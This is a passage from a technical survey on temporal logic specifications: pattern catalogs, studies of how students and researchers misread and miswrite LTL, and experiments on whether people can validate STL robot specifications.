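To find out whether the patterns matched what people write, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. They classified each one by hand and found that 511, or 92 percent, matched a pattern. Response, universality and absence accounted for 80 percent of the sample. About 80 percent of the specifications applied to the whole run, and nearly all the others were absence, universality or existence patterns, so formulas like the long response formula above were rare.

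The 92 percent figure somewhat overstates the catalog's coverage. Dwyer, his co-authors and people connected with them had written 139 of the specifications after the catalog existed, and all of these matched. Of the remaining 416, 89 percent matched. Dwyer and colleagues also counted 49 specifications as matches because they fitted new variants found during the survey. In 41 of these, some event must not occur between the trigger and the response, as in G(*request* → (¬*collided* U (*delivered* ∧ ¬*collided*))). Without the 49, the eight patterns still cover 83 percent of the full sample.

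The survey covers only requirements that people had formalized, and they may have avoided the ones that are hard to write. In specifications by Dwyer and his colleagues, the share with a scope other than "globally" rose from 5 percent before the catalog to 33 percent afterward. Part of the increase may come from differences between the projects, but it suggests that people had needed such scopes earlier and had not used them.

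About 10 of the collected formulas were clearly wrong: they either didn't match their English descriptions or made no sense. Dwyer and colleagues counted such a formula as a match if its intended meaning fitted a pattern. They weren't searching for errors, so the number is weak evidence of how common errors were.

### Catalogs for deadlines, probabilities and robots

The original patterns contain no clock times. Konrad and Cheng (2005) analyzed timing requirements from several industrial embedded systems and wrote patterns for them in three real-time logics. According to *Expressing Specification Patterns with TILCO*, these patterns cover durations, periodic events and the order of events in real time. For example, a response with a deadline becomes G(*request* → F≤30 *delivered*), which requires delivery within 30 time units of each request. Konrad and Cheng also supplied a restricted English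 grammar, so an author can pick a sentence and fill in its blanks without seeing the formula.

Grunske (2008), in *Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties*, presented a catalog called ProProST, based on a survey of 152 properties from academic examples and 48 others. In PCTL, absence and response with probability bounds can look like this:

| Requirement | PCTL formula |
|---|---|
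| With probability at least 0.99, the robot never collides | P≥0.99 [G ¬*collided*] |
| At every request, the probability of a delivery within five steps is at least 0.95 | P≥1 [G(*request* → P≥0.95 [F≤5 *delivered*])] |

A template for the response formula saves the specification writer from working out the nesting, but the writer still has to decide whether the bound applies to each request or to the whole shift. Konur proposes a tool that generates such formulas from English statements. In his example, "the probability that a robot searches forever is less than 0.1" becomes P<0.1 [G *searching*]. If the model is an MDP, the formula holds only if the probability is below 0.1 under every scheduler, a condition that isn't in the English sentence.

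*Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns* (Autili, Grunske and colleagues, 2015) combined the three families of patterns under one English grammar. The unified catalog has 58 patterns, more than many tools can check. For example, UPPAAL, a model checker for real-time systems, doesn't support nested temporal operators or time bounds on temporal operators (*A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time*, 2022), so someone writing a specification can choose the right pattern and still be unable to enter its formula.

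Robot missions also have recurring forms. "Visit the kitchen and the ward" can mean one visit to each in any order, F *kitchen* ∧ F *ward*, or a patrol that keeps returning to both, GF *kitchen* ∧ GF *ward*. An author who wants a visit to the kitchen and then the ward might write F(*kitchen* ∧ F *ward*), but this also permits an earlier visit to the ward. The author has to add ¬*ward* U *kitchen* to rule that out. Catalogs of mission patterns give each of these readings its own name, so the author has to choose one. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues have extended this work to quantitative missions, using a version of PCTL with rewards.

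### Experiments on reading and writing

Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns make specifications more likely to be correct, but they had only anecdotal evidence and noted that a definite answer would need experiments with people. Researchers at the University of Vienna later compared LTL, patterns, and EPL, a query language for monitoring event streams. An EPL specification starts with a verdict, such as "satisfied so far", and lists the event sequences that change it.

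Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, studied how well people understand finished specifications. They ran two experiments with 216 participants in total and randomly assigned each participant to one notation. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, describe the task as deciding whether a stated verdict was correct for a given specification and trace. They found patterns significantly easier to understand than EPL, and EPL significantly easier than LTL.

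Czepa and colleagues then tested how well 215 computer science students could write specifications. Each student received a short introduction to one notation a week in advance. They then had at most 90 minutes to formalize five rules from lending, medicine and construction, and could consult the introduction as they worked. One rule required a certified renovator to be present during all cleaning, from the discovery of lead contamination until the end of the renovation. Three experts graded the answers independently and discussed large differences. Czepa and colleagues excluded eight students, some of whom had given up early or answered in a different notation.

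The table gives the average scores for *semantic correctness*, which measures whether an answer has the same meaning as the rule. The students with industry experience also appear in the other rows.

| Group | LTL | EPL | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students (145) | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students (62) | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| At least one year in industry (59) | 31% | 44% | 49% |

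Participants in every group scored significantly higher with patterns than with LTL, and the effects were large. Only the bachelor's students scored significantly higher with patterns than with EPL. The time needed did not differ significantly between notations.

This is good evidence that patterns help beginners, but the students using them still scored only about 50 percent. They wrote expressions such as "*a* precedes *b*" instead of building the underlying formula, so they lost marks mainly by choosing the wrong pattern, scope or propositions. The experiment doesn't show whether patterns would also help people with years of practice in LTL.

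Confidence was a poor guide to correctness. Among students with industry experience, the LTL group agreed that the translation was right in 38 percent of responses and the pattern group in 34 percent, although the pattern group scored much higher.

Czepa and colleagues give ¬*activity₂* U *activity₁* as an example of a correct formula for the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. This is open to objection because the formula is false if neither activity ever happens, even though nobody has broken the rule. The catalog's precedence template avoids this problem by using W instead of U.

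### English sentences with exact meanings

In a pattern language with an English grammar, people read a sentence and the computer uses the corresponding formula. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether readers' understanding of the sentences matches the formulas in HanforPL, a language based on Konrad and Cheng's patterns. They showed participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, 17 patterns with four timing diagrams each and asked whether each diagram satisfied the sentence. A program determined the correct answers.

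Henkel and colleagues analyzed the answers of 36 people to 68 questions. The 26 without training in HanforPL answered 75 percent correctly and the 10 with training answered 79 percent correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would give 50 percent. Error rates on everyday requirements may be lower, because the questions concentrated on difficult phrases, or higher, because real requirements contain more complicated expressions than the letters, such as R and S, used in the test sentences. Experience in formal logic correlated with better scores (0.65), but experience in requirements engineering had no significant correlation with scores.

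| Phrase | Formal meaning tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R must change from false to true, so it doesn't count if R is true from the start | 11–17% |
| "then S holds afterwards" | S must hold immediately after the trigger | 42–53% |
| "R holds after at most *d* seconds" | R must hold permanently from then on | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also hold without R | 64% |
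| "if R holds, then S holds after at most *d* seconds" | S need hold only briefly | 89–92% |

Readers may not be able to tell from the wording that the two phrases with "after at most" differ in meaning. "The robot is stationary after at most 3 seconds" requires the robot to remain stationary forever. "If a person appears, the robot is stationary after at most 3 seconds" permits it to stop for a moment and drive on while the person is still there. Henkel and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to an oversight during an extension of the language. They left it in to see how readers would interpret it, and they propose adding "persistently" where the state has to last.

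Better wording won't remove every misunderstanding. For "if R holds, then S holds as well", 36 percent of participants saw a violation in a diagram where S was true and R was false, and a quarter made the same mistake on a second pattern. Someone who reads "if a person is in the corridor, the warning light is on" this way will assume the light must be off when the corridor is empty. About half the participants rejected a response that occurred at the same moment as its trigger, though the formal meaning allows it, just as LTL's F operator includes the present.

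Every question in the study used the scope "globally", so its results don't show how well people understand the other scopes.

### Choosing the wrong scope

A scope can exclude the runs that a requirement is about. An author who wants to rule out collisions before the delivery might select absence of *collided* before *delivered*. The template is F *delivered* → (¬*collided* U *delivered*). By the catalog's convention, a specification is true if the event that delimits its scope never occurs. In the first corridor model, a robot that has collided never delivers, so F *delivered* is false on every run with a collision and the formula is true. The formula is also true on every run with a delivery, because no collision can have come before it. It therefore holds for every policy, including one that always drives into an occupied corridor. Absence with the scope "globally" gives the intended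 requirement.

The "between" scope carries the same risk. If the warning light must stay on between entering and leaving the corridor, a robot that breaks down inside and never leaves may switch its light off without violating the formula. The scope "after entering until leaving" still applies to this robot, so it is usually the better choice for a protection that has to last through a failure and for a log that may end in the middle of a crossing.

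A less visible problem is that the catalog's informal definitions and LTL formulas can disagree when events repeat. *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns* (Bryndin, 2010) found this for the existence of P between Q and R. Suppose Q occurs, then P, then Q again, and then R. The catalog's diagram shows one stretch from the first Q to R, which contains a P. But the formula starts a new stretch at each Q, and the stretch from the second Q contains no P, so the formula is false.

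This matters when a label stays true for several steps. Suppose the robot must sound its horn at some point between *going* and *delivered*, and *going* is true throughout a crossing of ten steps. Each step, including the last, starts its own stretch, so the formula is satisfied only if the horn sounds at the last step. The specification's author probably meant the stretch to start only when *going* becomes true. *Events in Property Patterns* extends the catalog with such events, which it defines as changes in a variable's value.

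### Requirements that fit no pattern

In the 1999 survey, 44 specifications matched no pattern. Someone whose requirement fits no pattern can look for a more flexible language, such as the one Bauer, Leucker and Streit present in *SALT*. It builds on the idea of patterns and adds nested scopes, exceptions and regular expressions.

Requirements about what remains possible are a particular gap in the catalog. Dwyer and colleagues note that all their LTL and CTL templates describe what happens on *all* paths. The requirement "a reset is possible from every situation", written AG EF *reset* in CTL, also needs the quantifier E. A specification writer can insert EF *reset* into the universality template, but has to work out without help from the catalog that EF is the right operator.

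## How students and researchers misread and miswrite LTL

Someone whose requirement fits no pattern has to write the formula directly. Greenman and colleagues studied how often people get such formulas wrong and why. They distinguish a *mistake*, which may be a slip or due to tiredness, from a *misconception*, a wrong idea of what an operator means. Unlike a slip, which may not recur, a misconception leads the same person to repeat the error and can keep them from noticing it.

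### The four-round study

The 2022 study took two years. In round 1, 90 students in an applied logic course at a private US university used Quizius, a program in which learners answer questions and write new ones for each other. Quizius tends to show the questions people disagree about. The researchers supplied only eight questions for each direction of translation, because experts tend to overlook difficulties they no longer have. The students wrote 177 questions, and their answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions to test in later rounds.

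In those rounds, participants translated English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
| Questions per person | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Wrong answers, English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
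| Wrong answers, LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The students in rounds 2 and 4 came from later years of the same course. The researchers had all seen LTL before, and each answered a random selection of the questions, including two that asked for a formula. In round 4, the students explained their reasoning aloud during a video call, which helped the group tell misconceptions from slips.

In every round, people wrote wrong formulas about twice as often as they wrote wrong descriptions. They did even better with single traces. In this task, the group labeled errors in 64 of 513 answers in round 2, 4 of 116 in round 3 and 14 of 99 in round 4. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reanalyzed these answers in *STL* and found signs that traces violating a formula are harder to judge than traces satisfying it.

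A program graded the students' formulas by testing whether each was equivalent to the correct one, so an unusual but correct answer counted as right. Diagnosing the wrong answers took human judgment. Two members of the group defined types of error and revised the definitions over eight practice rounds. They then labeled 28 formulas independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but not that the categories match what the participants were thinking. The best evidence of a match is the spoken explanations from round 4.

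### "The light is on exactly once"

One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. The first formula in the table is correct, and participants wrote the other three.

| Formula | Traces that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*) | Red is on exactly once |
| F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*) | Red is on at least once, but only finitely often |
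| (¬*red* U *red*) ∧ F(*red* → X G ¬*red*) | Red is on at least once and off at least once |
| ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ G ¬*red*) | None |

The correct formula requires the light to be off until some state in which it is on, and then off in every later state.

People who write the second formula seem to read F as "go to the first state where the light is on, and check the rest from there". But the rest can be checked from any state where the light is on, including the last, so the light may flash fifty times before that. This error appeared in four of the researchers' answers in round 3, and in the answers of twelve students in round 2 and three in round 4. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

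For the delivery robot, "it crosses the corridor exactly once" would become F(*going* ∧ X G ¬*going*). If every run ends with the robot standing still forever, this formula requires only that the robot cross at least once.

The third formula fails because its two halves can refer to different states. An implication is true wherever its condition is false, so the part after F is true in any state where the light is off, and a light that blinks forever satisfies the whole formula. Replacing that F with G would make the formula correct.

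The fourth formula lacks an X. Since G includes the present, the light would have to be on and off in the same state.

Students also claimed seven times in the first two rounds that LTL could not express a sentence they had been given, and they were wrong each time.

### The main misconceptions

The next table gives an example of each of five common errors. In the last column, "wrong" and "right" refer to the formulas in the same row.

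| Error | Requirement | Wrong formula | Right formula | Trace that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | *red* → F *blue* | G(*red* → F *blue*) | Red is off at first and on at the next step, and blue never comes on: satisfies only the wrong one |
| Weak until | Red stays on until blue comes on, if it ever does | *red* U *blue* | *red* W *blue* | Red is always on and blue never is: satisfies only the right one |
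| Exclusive until | The motor runs until arrival, then is off | *motor* U *arrived* | *motor* U (*arrived* ∧ ¬*motor*) | The motor keeps running forever after arrival: satisfies only the wrong one |
| Bad state index | Red is on exactly once | ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ G ¬*red*) | ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*) | Red is on at the first step only: satisfies only the right one |
| Over-strong F | Red is on exactly once | F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*) | ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*) | On, off, on, then off forever: satisfies only the wrong one |

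**Implicit G** was the most common error in written formulas, with 47 cases in round 2, 7 in round 3 and 10 in round 4. Every question that asked for a formula had at least one answer with a missing G. Readers also tended to add a G that wasn't there. The formula *red* → X X X *red* concerns only a light that is on in the first state, but some wrote that *whenever* the light is on, it is on again three steps later. Someone who makes both mistakes can't find a missing G by rereading the formula.

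**Weak until** errors appeared mainly when people read formulas rather than wrote them. Half the students in round 2, 9 of the 11 in round 4, and two researchers thought that *red* U *blue* could be true even if blue never came on. Only two written formulas showed the error, but people who write correct formulas can still hold the misconception. For example, (*red* U *blue*) ∧ F *blue* is correct, but its writer may have added F *blue* because they thought U doesn't guarantee that blue comes on. The group found some misconceptions behind correct answers in spot checks but did not count them systematically.

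**Exclusive until** is the belief that the left side must become false when the right side becomes true. Asked to describe (*red* U *blue*) ∧ G *red*, some participants answered that nothing could satisfy it. The formula means that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues show in *Eventually, Understanding* how everyday English encourages the confusion. If a robot's motor is on until the robot reaches its destination, most listeners will assume that the motor then stops. But a robot that won't leave its dock until the battery is full need not leave at that moment. None of the formulas participants wrote in the 2022 study showed this error, so there is less evidence that it affects how people write specifications than how they read them.

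People also misused U in other ways when writing formulas. A common mistake was to add a G, as in G *red* U ¬*red*. Any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies this formula, because an until formula is true immediately if its right side is true. Greenman and colleagues make a small error in calling it unsatisfiable.

A **bad state index** error puts the right condition at the wrong step. Two students and two researchers wrote *x* ∧ *y* where they needed *x* ∧ X *y*, apparently reading "and" as "and then". Thirteen other answers made a similar mistake with implication. These people seem to have wanted an implication whose right side starts at the next step, which exists in PSL, a specification language used for hardware.

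Notation caused further errors. Students in round 2 used Electrum, which at the time wrote the X operator as `after`. Some put it between two conditions, as in "red after not red", because the English word works that way. Electrum treated the space before `after` as "and", so the formula had a different meaning but produced no error message. The maintainers of Alloy, the language that Electrum extends, agreed to change this rule after the researchers reported the problem, and the course renamed the operator `next_state`. Experience with programming can also mislead people. The slides for *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues) quote someone who thought that putting `next_state` before `eventually` made no sense, because "eventually should already evaluate to true or false".

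### The follow-up on finite and infinite traces

In 2024, Greenman and colleagues published a follow-up with more than 3,000 answers. They tested two groups of UK students taking a course on LTLf, students in a US course on embedded systems, and attendees of a research symposium on LTLf in artificial intelligence. The UK students and the symposium group had to answer many questions twice, once for LTL and once for LTLf.

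| Group | People | Wrong formulas | Wrong descriptions | Wrong trace judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| Symposium | 24 | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| US students before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| US students after a lecture on LTL | 24 | 63% | 39% | 20% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The US students' second test, for example, was harder than their first, so the small improvement may understate what they learned.

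"Red is on exactly once" again led people to write F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*). The group counted 24 such formulas from 14 people. Eight of the formulas came from the symposium, where respondents made the error in both logics, so four people must have written them. Each person there received only two of the five writing questions, so only about ten would have seen this one.

The US students also showed a misconception that had seemed unimportant in 2022. Some beginners think that X constrains every step up to the one it refers to, so that X X X *red* means the red light stays on for three steps. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", eleven answers had the form G ¬X X X *red*, which forbids red in every state from the fourth onward. The correct formula is G ¬(*red* ∧ X *red* ∧ X X *red*).

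Other errors concerned the end of a trace. Respondents to one question had to describe G(*red* → X(¬*red* ∧ X *red*)) over finite traces, with the strong next. Every red state requires another one two steps later, so a finite trace satisfies the formula only if the red light never comes on. Seven answers missed this, including one that described a blinking light and added that the trace needs at least three states. Conversely, six student answers gave F G *green* as an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state". That formula is correct in LTLf, but LTL traces are infinite and have no final state.

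### Whether English causes the errors

The group's categories describe what is wrong with a formula but not always why somebody wrote it. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), Gordon reanalyzed the wrong formulas from rounds 3 and 4, looking for causes in the way English conveys time. He chose those rounds because the group had already reworded unclear questions by then.

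Listeners often understand more than a sentence states. "The robot picked up the parcel and drove to the ward" suggests that it picked up the parcel first. A speaker can add "but not in that order" without contradiction, so the order is not part of what "and" means. Linguists call such an added meaning an *implicature*. LTL's ∧ has no implicature, so the author has to write any order explicitly. An English sentence can also be ambiguous between a habit and a single occasion. Gordon's example, "The door will open when you approach", could mean that the door opens every time or only once.

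Gordon connected 12 of 15 researchers' mistakes and 12 of 25 students' mistakes to effects of this kind. In most of them, the writer confused a habit with a single occasion, and nearly all of these matched the missing G of the original catalog. Three researchers' formulas would have been right, or closer to right, if ∧ meant "and then". Two students' formulas had the same problem with "if … then". Another researcher wrote F *red* → X(¬*red* ∧ X *red*) to say that a light goes off and on again whenever it is on. LTL evaluates the right side from the start of the trace. The right side would make sense if it were evaluated from the moment the light came on, which is how a reader of English would take it.

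The explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it. Gordon assigned the categories alone, although he reviewed them several weeks later, and he developed them from the same answers they are meant to explain. He also counted a mistake under a category that explained only part of it. He acknowledges that some mistakes may have been random slips. Nobody recorded how many participants were native speakers of English.

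The numbers are also slightly uncertain. The percentages in the 2022 study work out to 16 wrong formulas from researchers and 26 from students in round 4, one more in each case than Gordon counts. For one of the five sentences, his table shows four related mistakes by researchers but only two category labels. The printed labels therefore cover at most 10 of the researchers' 15 mistakes.

People can write the same wrong formula because they misunderstand the English sentence or because they misunderstand LTL. When people read *red* → X X X *red* as a statement about every step, no English sentence has misled them, though they may be applying English habits to the formula. Gordon allows for both possibilities. They need different remedies, because rewording a requirement helps only if the sentence is the problem. An experiment could ask people to judge traces against the English sentence first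 and then against their own formula. If they judged the traces correctly against the sentence but incorrectly against the formula, the error would lie in their understanding of LTL.

### Weighing the evidence about experts

Both studies by Greenman's group support the claim that experts miswrite LTL, but the percentages are easy to overinterpret because they count wrong answers rather than the people who gave them. Researchers got 16 of 58 formulas wrong (28 percent). Each of the 29 researchers wrote two formulas, so between 8 and 16 of them made an error. Even if all the answers were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 18 to 40 percent. At the symposium, 32 of about 95 formulas were wrong. Each respondent could write up to four, so as few as eight people may account for all the errors.

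The participants' level of expertise is also unclear. In the 2022 study, "researchers" were people with prior exposure to LTL, recruited through the group's colleagues. Of the 29, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods, but the survey deliberately didn't ask them to rate their expertise. At the symposium, 11 people described themselves as knowledgeable about LTLf. Only ten people finished the survey in the 15 minutes the organizers allowed. Six others answered later in the spring and may have been colleagues who hadn't attended. The UK students had a lower error rate, but they did the test as homework just after lectures on the subject, so the comparison doesn't show that students write better formulas than specialists.

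For the later rounds of the 2022 study, Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions in round 1, so the questions were not a random sample of requirements either. They also counted some answers as wrong that were correct under another reasonable reading. For instance, "blue will turn on" may mean that blue is on now or later, or that it changes from off to on. Without the 18 such answers in round 2, the error rate falls from 47 to about 41 percent. On the other hand, the sentences were short and had at most three propositions. Real specifications are often longer, so they offer more opportunities for error.

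Finally, participants mostly worked without tools. Students in round 2 could check a formula's syntax but were asked not to check its meaning. In practice, an author would run the formula against a model and might see a counterexample, which would expose the formula for "exactly once" that no trace satisfies. A counterexample would be less likely to expose a missing G or the mistake of reading F as stronger than it is, because these errors usually weaken the formula. Neither study measured how many errors remain after normal use of a checker.

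There is therefore good evidence that people who work with LTL sometimes write the wrong formula for a one-sentence requirement. The same kinds of error recurred across courses, notations and groups of researchers. We don't know how often experienced specification writers make these errors in their own projects.

### Other temporal logics

Searches of arXiv found no comparable studies of CTL or PCTL, though such studies may exist elsewhere. There are no known figures for how often people confuse AF AG with FG, mistake a failure of P≥0.99 under one scheduler for a failure under all of them, or read a bound on each request as a bound on a whole shift. Greenman and colleagues warn against reusing their questions for another logic, because they wouldn't test that logic's particular features. The LTL error rates therefore can't be applied to CTL or PCTL. Some of the errors probably carry over,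 such as omitting "always", because PCTL formulas also apply to a single state unless the writer extends them.

Other experiments with formal languages suggest similar difficulties but measure different things. The Vienna experiments scored how well people handled LTL compared with patterns, but did not catalog their misconceptions. The experiments on signal temporal logic tested whether people could judge finished specifications. Siu and colleagues describe older experiments with Z, a notation for specifying software, in which trained computer scientists sometimes relied on everyday reasoning instead of the formal rules.

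The closest evidence for a logic with deadlines comes from a survey on metric interval temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to F and G. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, report preliminary results without error counts. They asked for a formula meaning that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. With *fast* for a speed above 100, one person with a background in formal logic wrote

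F≤30 (*fast* → G≤20 *fast*)

Like the third formula for "exactly once", this one mistakenly puts an implication inside F. If the vehicle is slow at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true then. If it is never slow in that time, it is fast for the first 20 seconds, so the implication is true at the start. The formula is therefore true whatever the vehicle does, even if it never moves. Replacing → with ∧ gives the intended requirement.

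## Whether people can judge a finished specification by reading it

The person who approves a robot's rules may not have written them. Sometimes a program inferred them from example runs. The approver still has to decide whether a robot that obeys the rules will behave as intended. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have run two experiments on how well people do this, both using signal temporal logic (STL).

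### Signal temporal logic

STL applies the operators of LTL to *signals*, real-valued quantities that change over time, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a person. Its basic statements are comparisons such as *distance* > 1, and each temporal operator has a time interval. G[0,30] (*distance* > 1) means that the distance stays above 1 for the next 30 time units. F[0,30] (*distance* ≤ 1) means that the distance is 1 or less at some time in that period. Each interval is measured from the moment its operator applies, so F[0,10] G[0,5] *p* means that *p* holds for 5 units from some moment within the next 10.

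STL also has what *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) calls quantitative robustness semantics, which measure by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Under the usual definition, the first formula above has a *robustness* of 0.4 if the robot's closest distance is 1.4, and −0.3 if it is 0.7.

### Three constraints that look right

Someone approving a finished specification has to consider every run that its constraints together allow, while translating a sentence into LTL involves only one statement and judging a trace involves only one run.

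Suppose the delivery robot moves on a grid with five columns (*x* = 0 to 4) and two lanes (*y* = 0 and 1). It starts at (0, 0), the ward is at (4, 0), and a person stands still at (2, 0). At each step the robot can move one cell along its lane, switch lanes or stay where it is, and it parks once it reaches the ward. It should get there without ever entering the person's cell. The specification has three constraints:

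| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F[0,2] G[0,3] (*y* = 1) | Within two steps, it is in the upper lane and stays there for three more steps |
| G[0,6] ¬(*x* = 2 ∧ *y* = 0) | It keeps out of the person's cell for the first six steps |
| F[0,10] (*x* = 4 ∧ *y* = 0) | It reaches the ward within ten steps |

The run the author intended satisfies all three constraints. The robot switches to the upper lane, passes the person at step 3, and reaches the ward at step 6. But the constraints also allow a run in which the robot switches to the upper lane at step 1, waits there until step 4, and switches back at step 5. It then drives straight along the lower lane, hits the person at step 7, and reaches the ward at step 9.

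The specification is unsafe because of how its time limits combine. A robot that enters the person's cell at step 7 can't reach the ward before step 9, so a deadline of eight steps would have made the specification safe. Extending the second constraint to ten steps would also have worked. A reader who checks the constraints one at a time has no reason to compare the second constraint's 6 steps with the deadline's 10.

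Approving a specification also takes more work than rejecting it. A reader can reject it after finding one harmful run that it allows, but can't approve it just because they have found good runs, however many. Even on this small grid, the robot has up to four options at each step, so ten steps allow up to about a million sequences of moves.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues gave a task of this kind to 62 adults, drawn from a pool of public volunteers and from formal methods research groups. Each judged 30 of 60 cases. Each case had a map and a specification for the plans of a blue team, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red agent. The red agents never moved, and some maps had none. Participants could answer that every plan meeting the specification would win, that some such plan could lose, or that no plan could meet it.

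Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between people. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 percent, but half of the specifications were valid, so anyone who approved all of them would have scored about 50 percent. Scoring above 33 percent doesn't prove that participants understood much, because someone who blindly answered "valid" four times out of five, and split the remaining answers evenly between the other two options, would also average 45 percent.

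Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, as English text with one proposition per line and nested parts indented, and as decision trees. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats, although participants tended to prefer the text. The length and nesting of a specification had no significant effect on accuracy either.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). They rated their own familiarity, and the researchers lowered a rating if the person's explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic. Education significantly predicted the score in the main analysis but not in a separate correlation test. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

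The most worrying result for safety was a bias toward approval. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong about valid specifications, and the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. On the grid above, such a reader would find the run through the upper lane and approve. But the error rate may overstate how often people approved bad specifications, because participants who rejected one for the wrong reason were also counted as wrong.

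### Asking people to show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), again including Siu, tried to improve on this result with *active learning*, in which learners work with the material as well as read it. In their game, a single agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one cell of a red player. Each participant judged whether each of ten specifications was valid.

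One group only had to answer. The other two first had to draw runs on the map that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning runs to approve it or one losing run to reject it. For one of these two groups, a program checked each run and refused any that broke the specification.

Of the 55 people who finished, the researchers set aside four who had been thinking aloud and eight who seemed to have given up. That leaves 43:

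| Group | People | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 13 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 15 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 15 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The groups that drew runs took significantly longer than the one that didn't, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. (The paper reports an *F* statistic of 0.0804 with a *p*-value of 0.453, but that *p*-value fits 0.804, so the printed statistic probably has an extra zero.) The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit from drawing. From the figures in the table, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of drawing with feedback runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16.

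Overall accuracy was 45 percent in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second, but these figures are not directly comparable because the second experiment had only two possible answers and left out people who gave up. Participants scored 12 percentage points above guessing in the first experiment and 15 in the second.

The bias toward approval did not clearly recur in the second experiment, where a specification's validity had no significant effect on accuracy. That experiment had fewer participants, and they could not lose a point by rejecting a specification for the wrong reason. Either difference might explain the change. Familiarity with formal methods also had no significant effect, but only seven people rated theirs above 3 out of 5.

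Without feedback, 34 percent of the runs that people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than people who correctly rejected it. The approvers had found winning runs that the specification allowed, but such runs don't show that a specification is valid. Some of the people who rejected it were right but supported their answer with a run that the specification didn't allow.

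Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing runs may make people focus on only a few of the possibilities. One participant described a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal'". This person first looked for any way the robot could get itself tagged, then checked whether it could miss the deadline.

### Objections to the experiments

Both experiments used an artificial game, and a hospital engineer may judge rules for a corridor better than a volunteer judges rules for capture the flag. Hurley and colleagues agree that people who know the task domain would be more useful participants. In other ways, the game made the task easier, because the opponents stood still and winning had an exact definition, unlike a requirement such as "don't frighten the patients". Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets in the first experiment were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those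 of any real system. He and his co-authors also declined to treat their percentages as estimates of how people perform in real validation.

Unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the poor accuracy, since people judged the English version of each formula no more accurately. It may have contributed, though, because several participants in both experiments had trouble with the symbols and everyone learned the task in a single session. Hurley and colleagues left English out of their experiment because earlier research had found that it led readers to fall back on everyday reasoning. Even people who use formal logic for a living rarely practice checking specifications by hand, so a short course in finding loopholes might help them more than further training in logic, but nobody has tested this.

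Participants also had no model checker. A model checker could have found the fatal run on the grid at once, but only after someone had written "never enter the person's cell" as a formula. The experiments measured how people perform unaided, so they don't show how much tools would improve the result.

People do better on narrower tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without training in logic successfully wrote and interpreted LTLf queries through an interface that returned videos of an agent. This task is narrower because a query retrieves examples of a behavior, so the person writing it doesn't have to rule out everything else the agent might do. Some participants still had difficulty with the part of a query that constrains what happens between its start and end.

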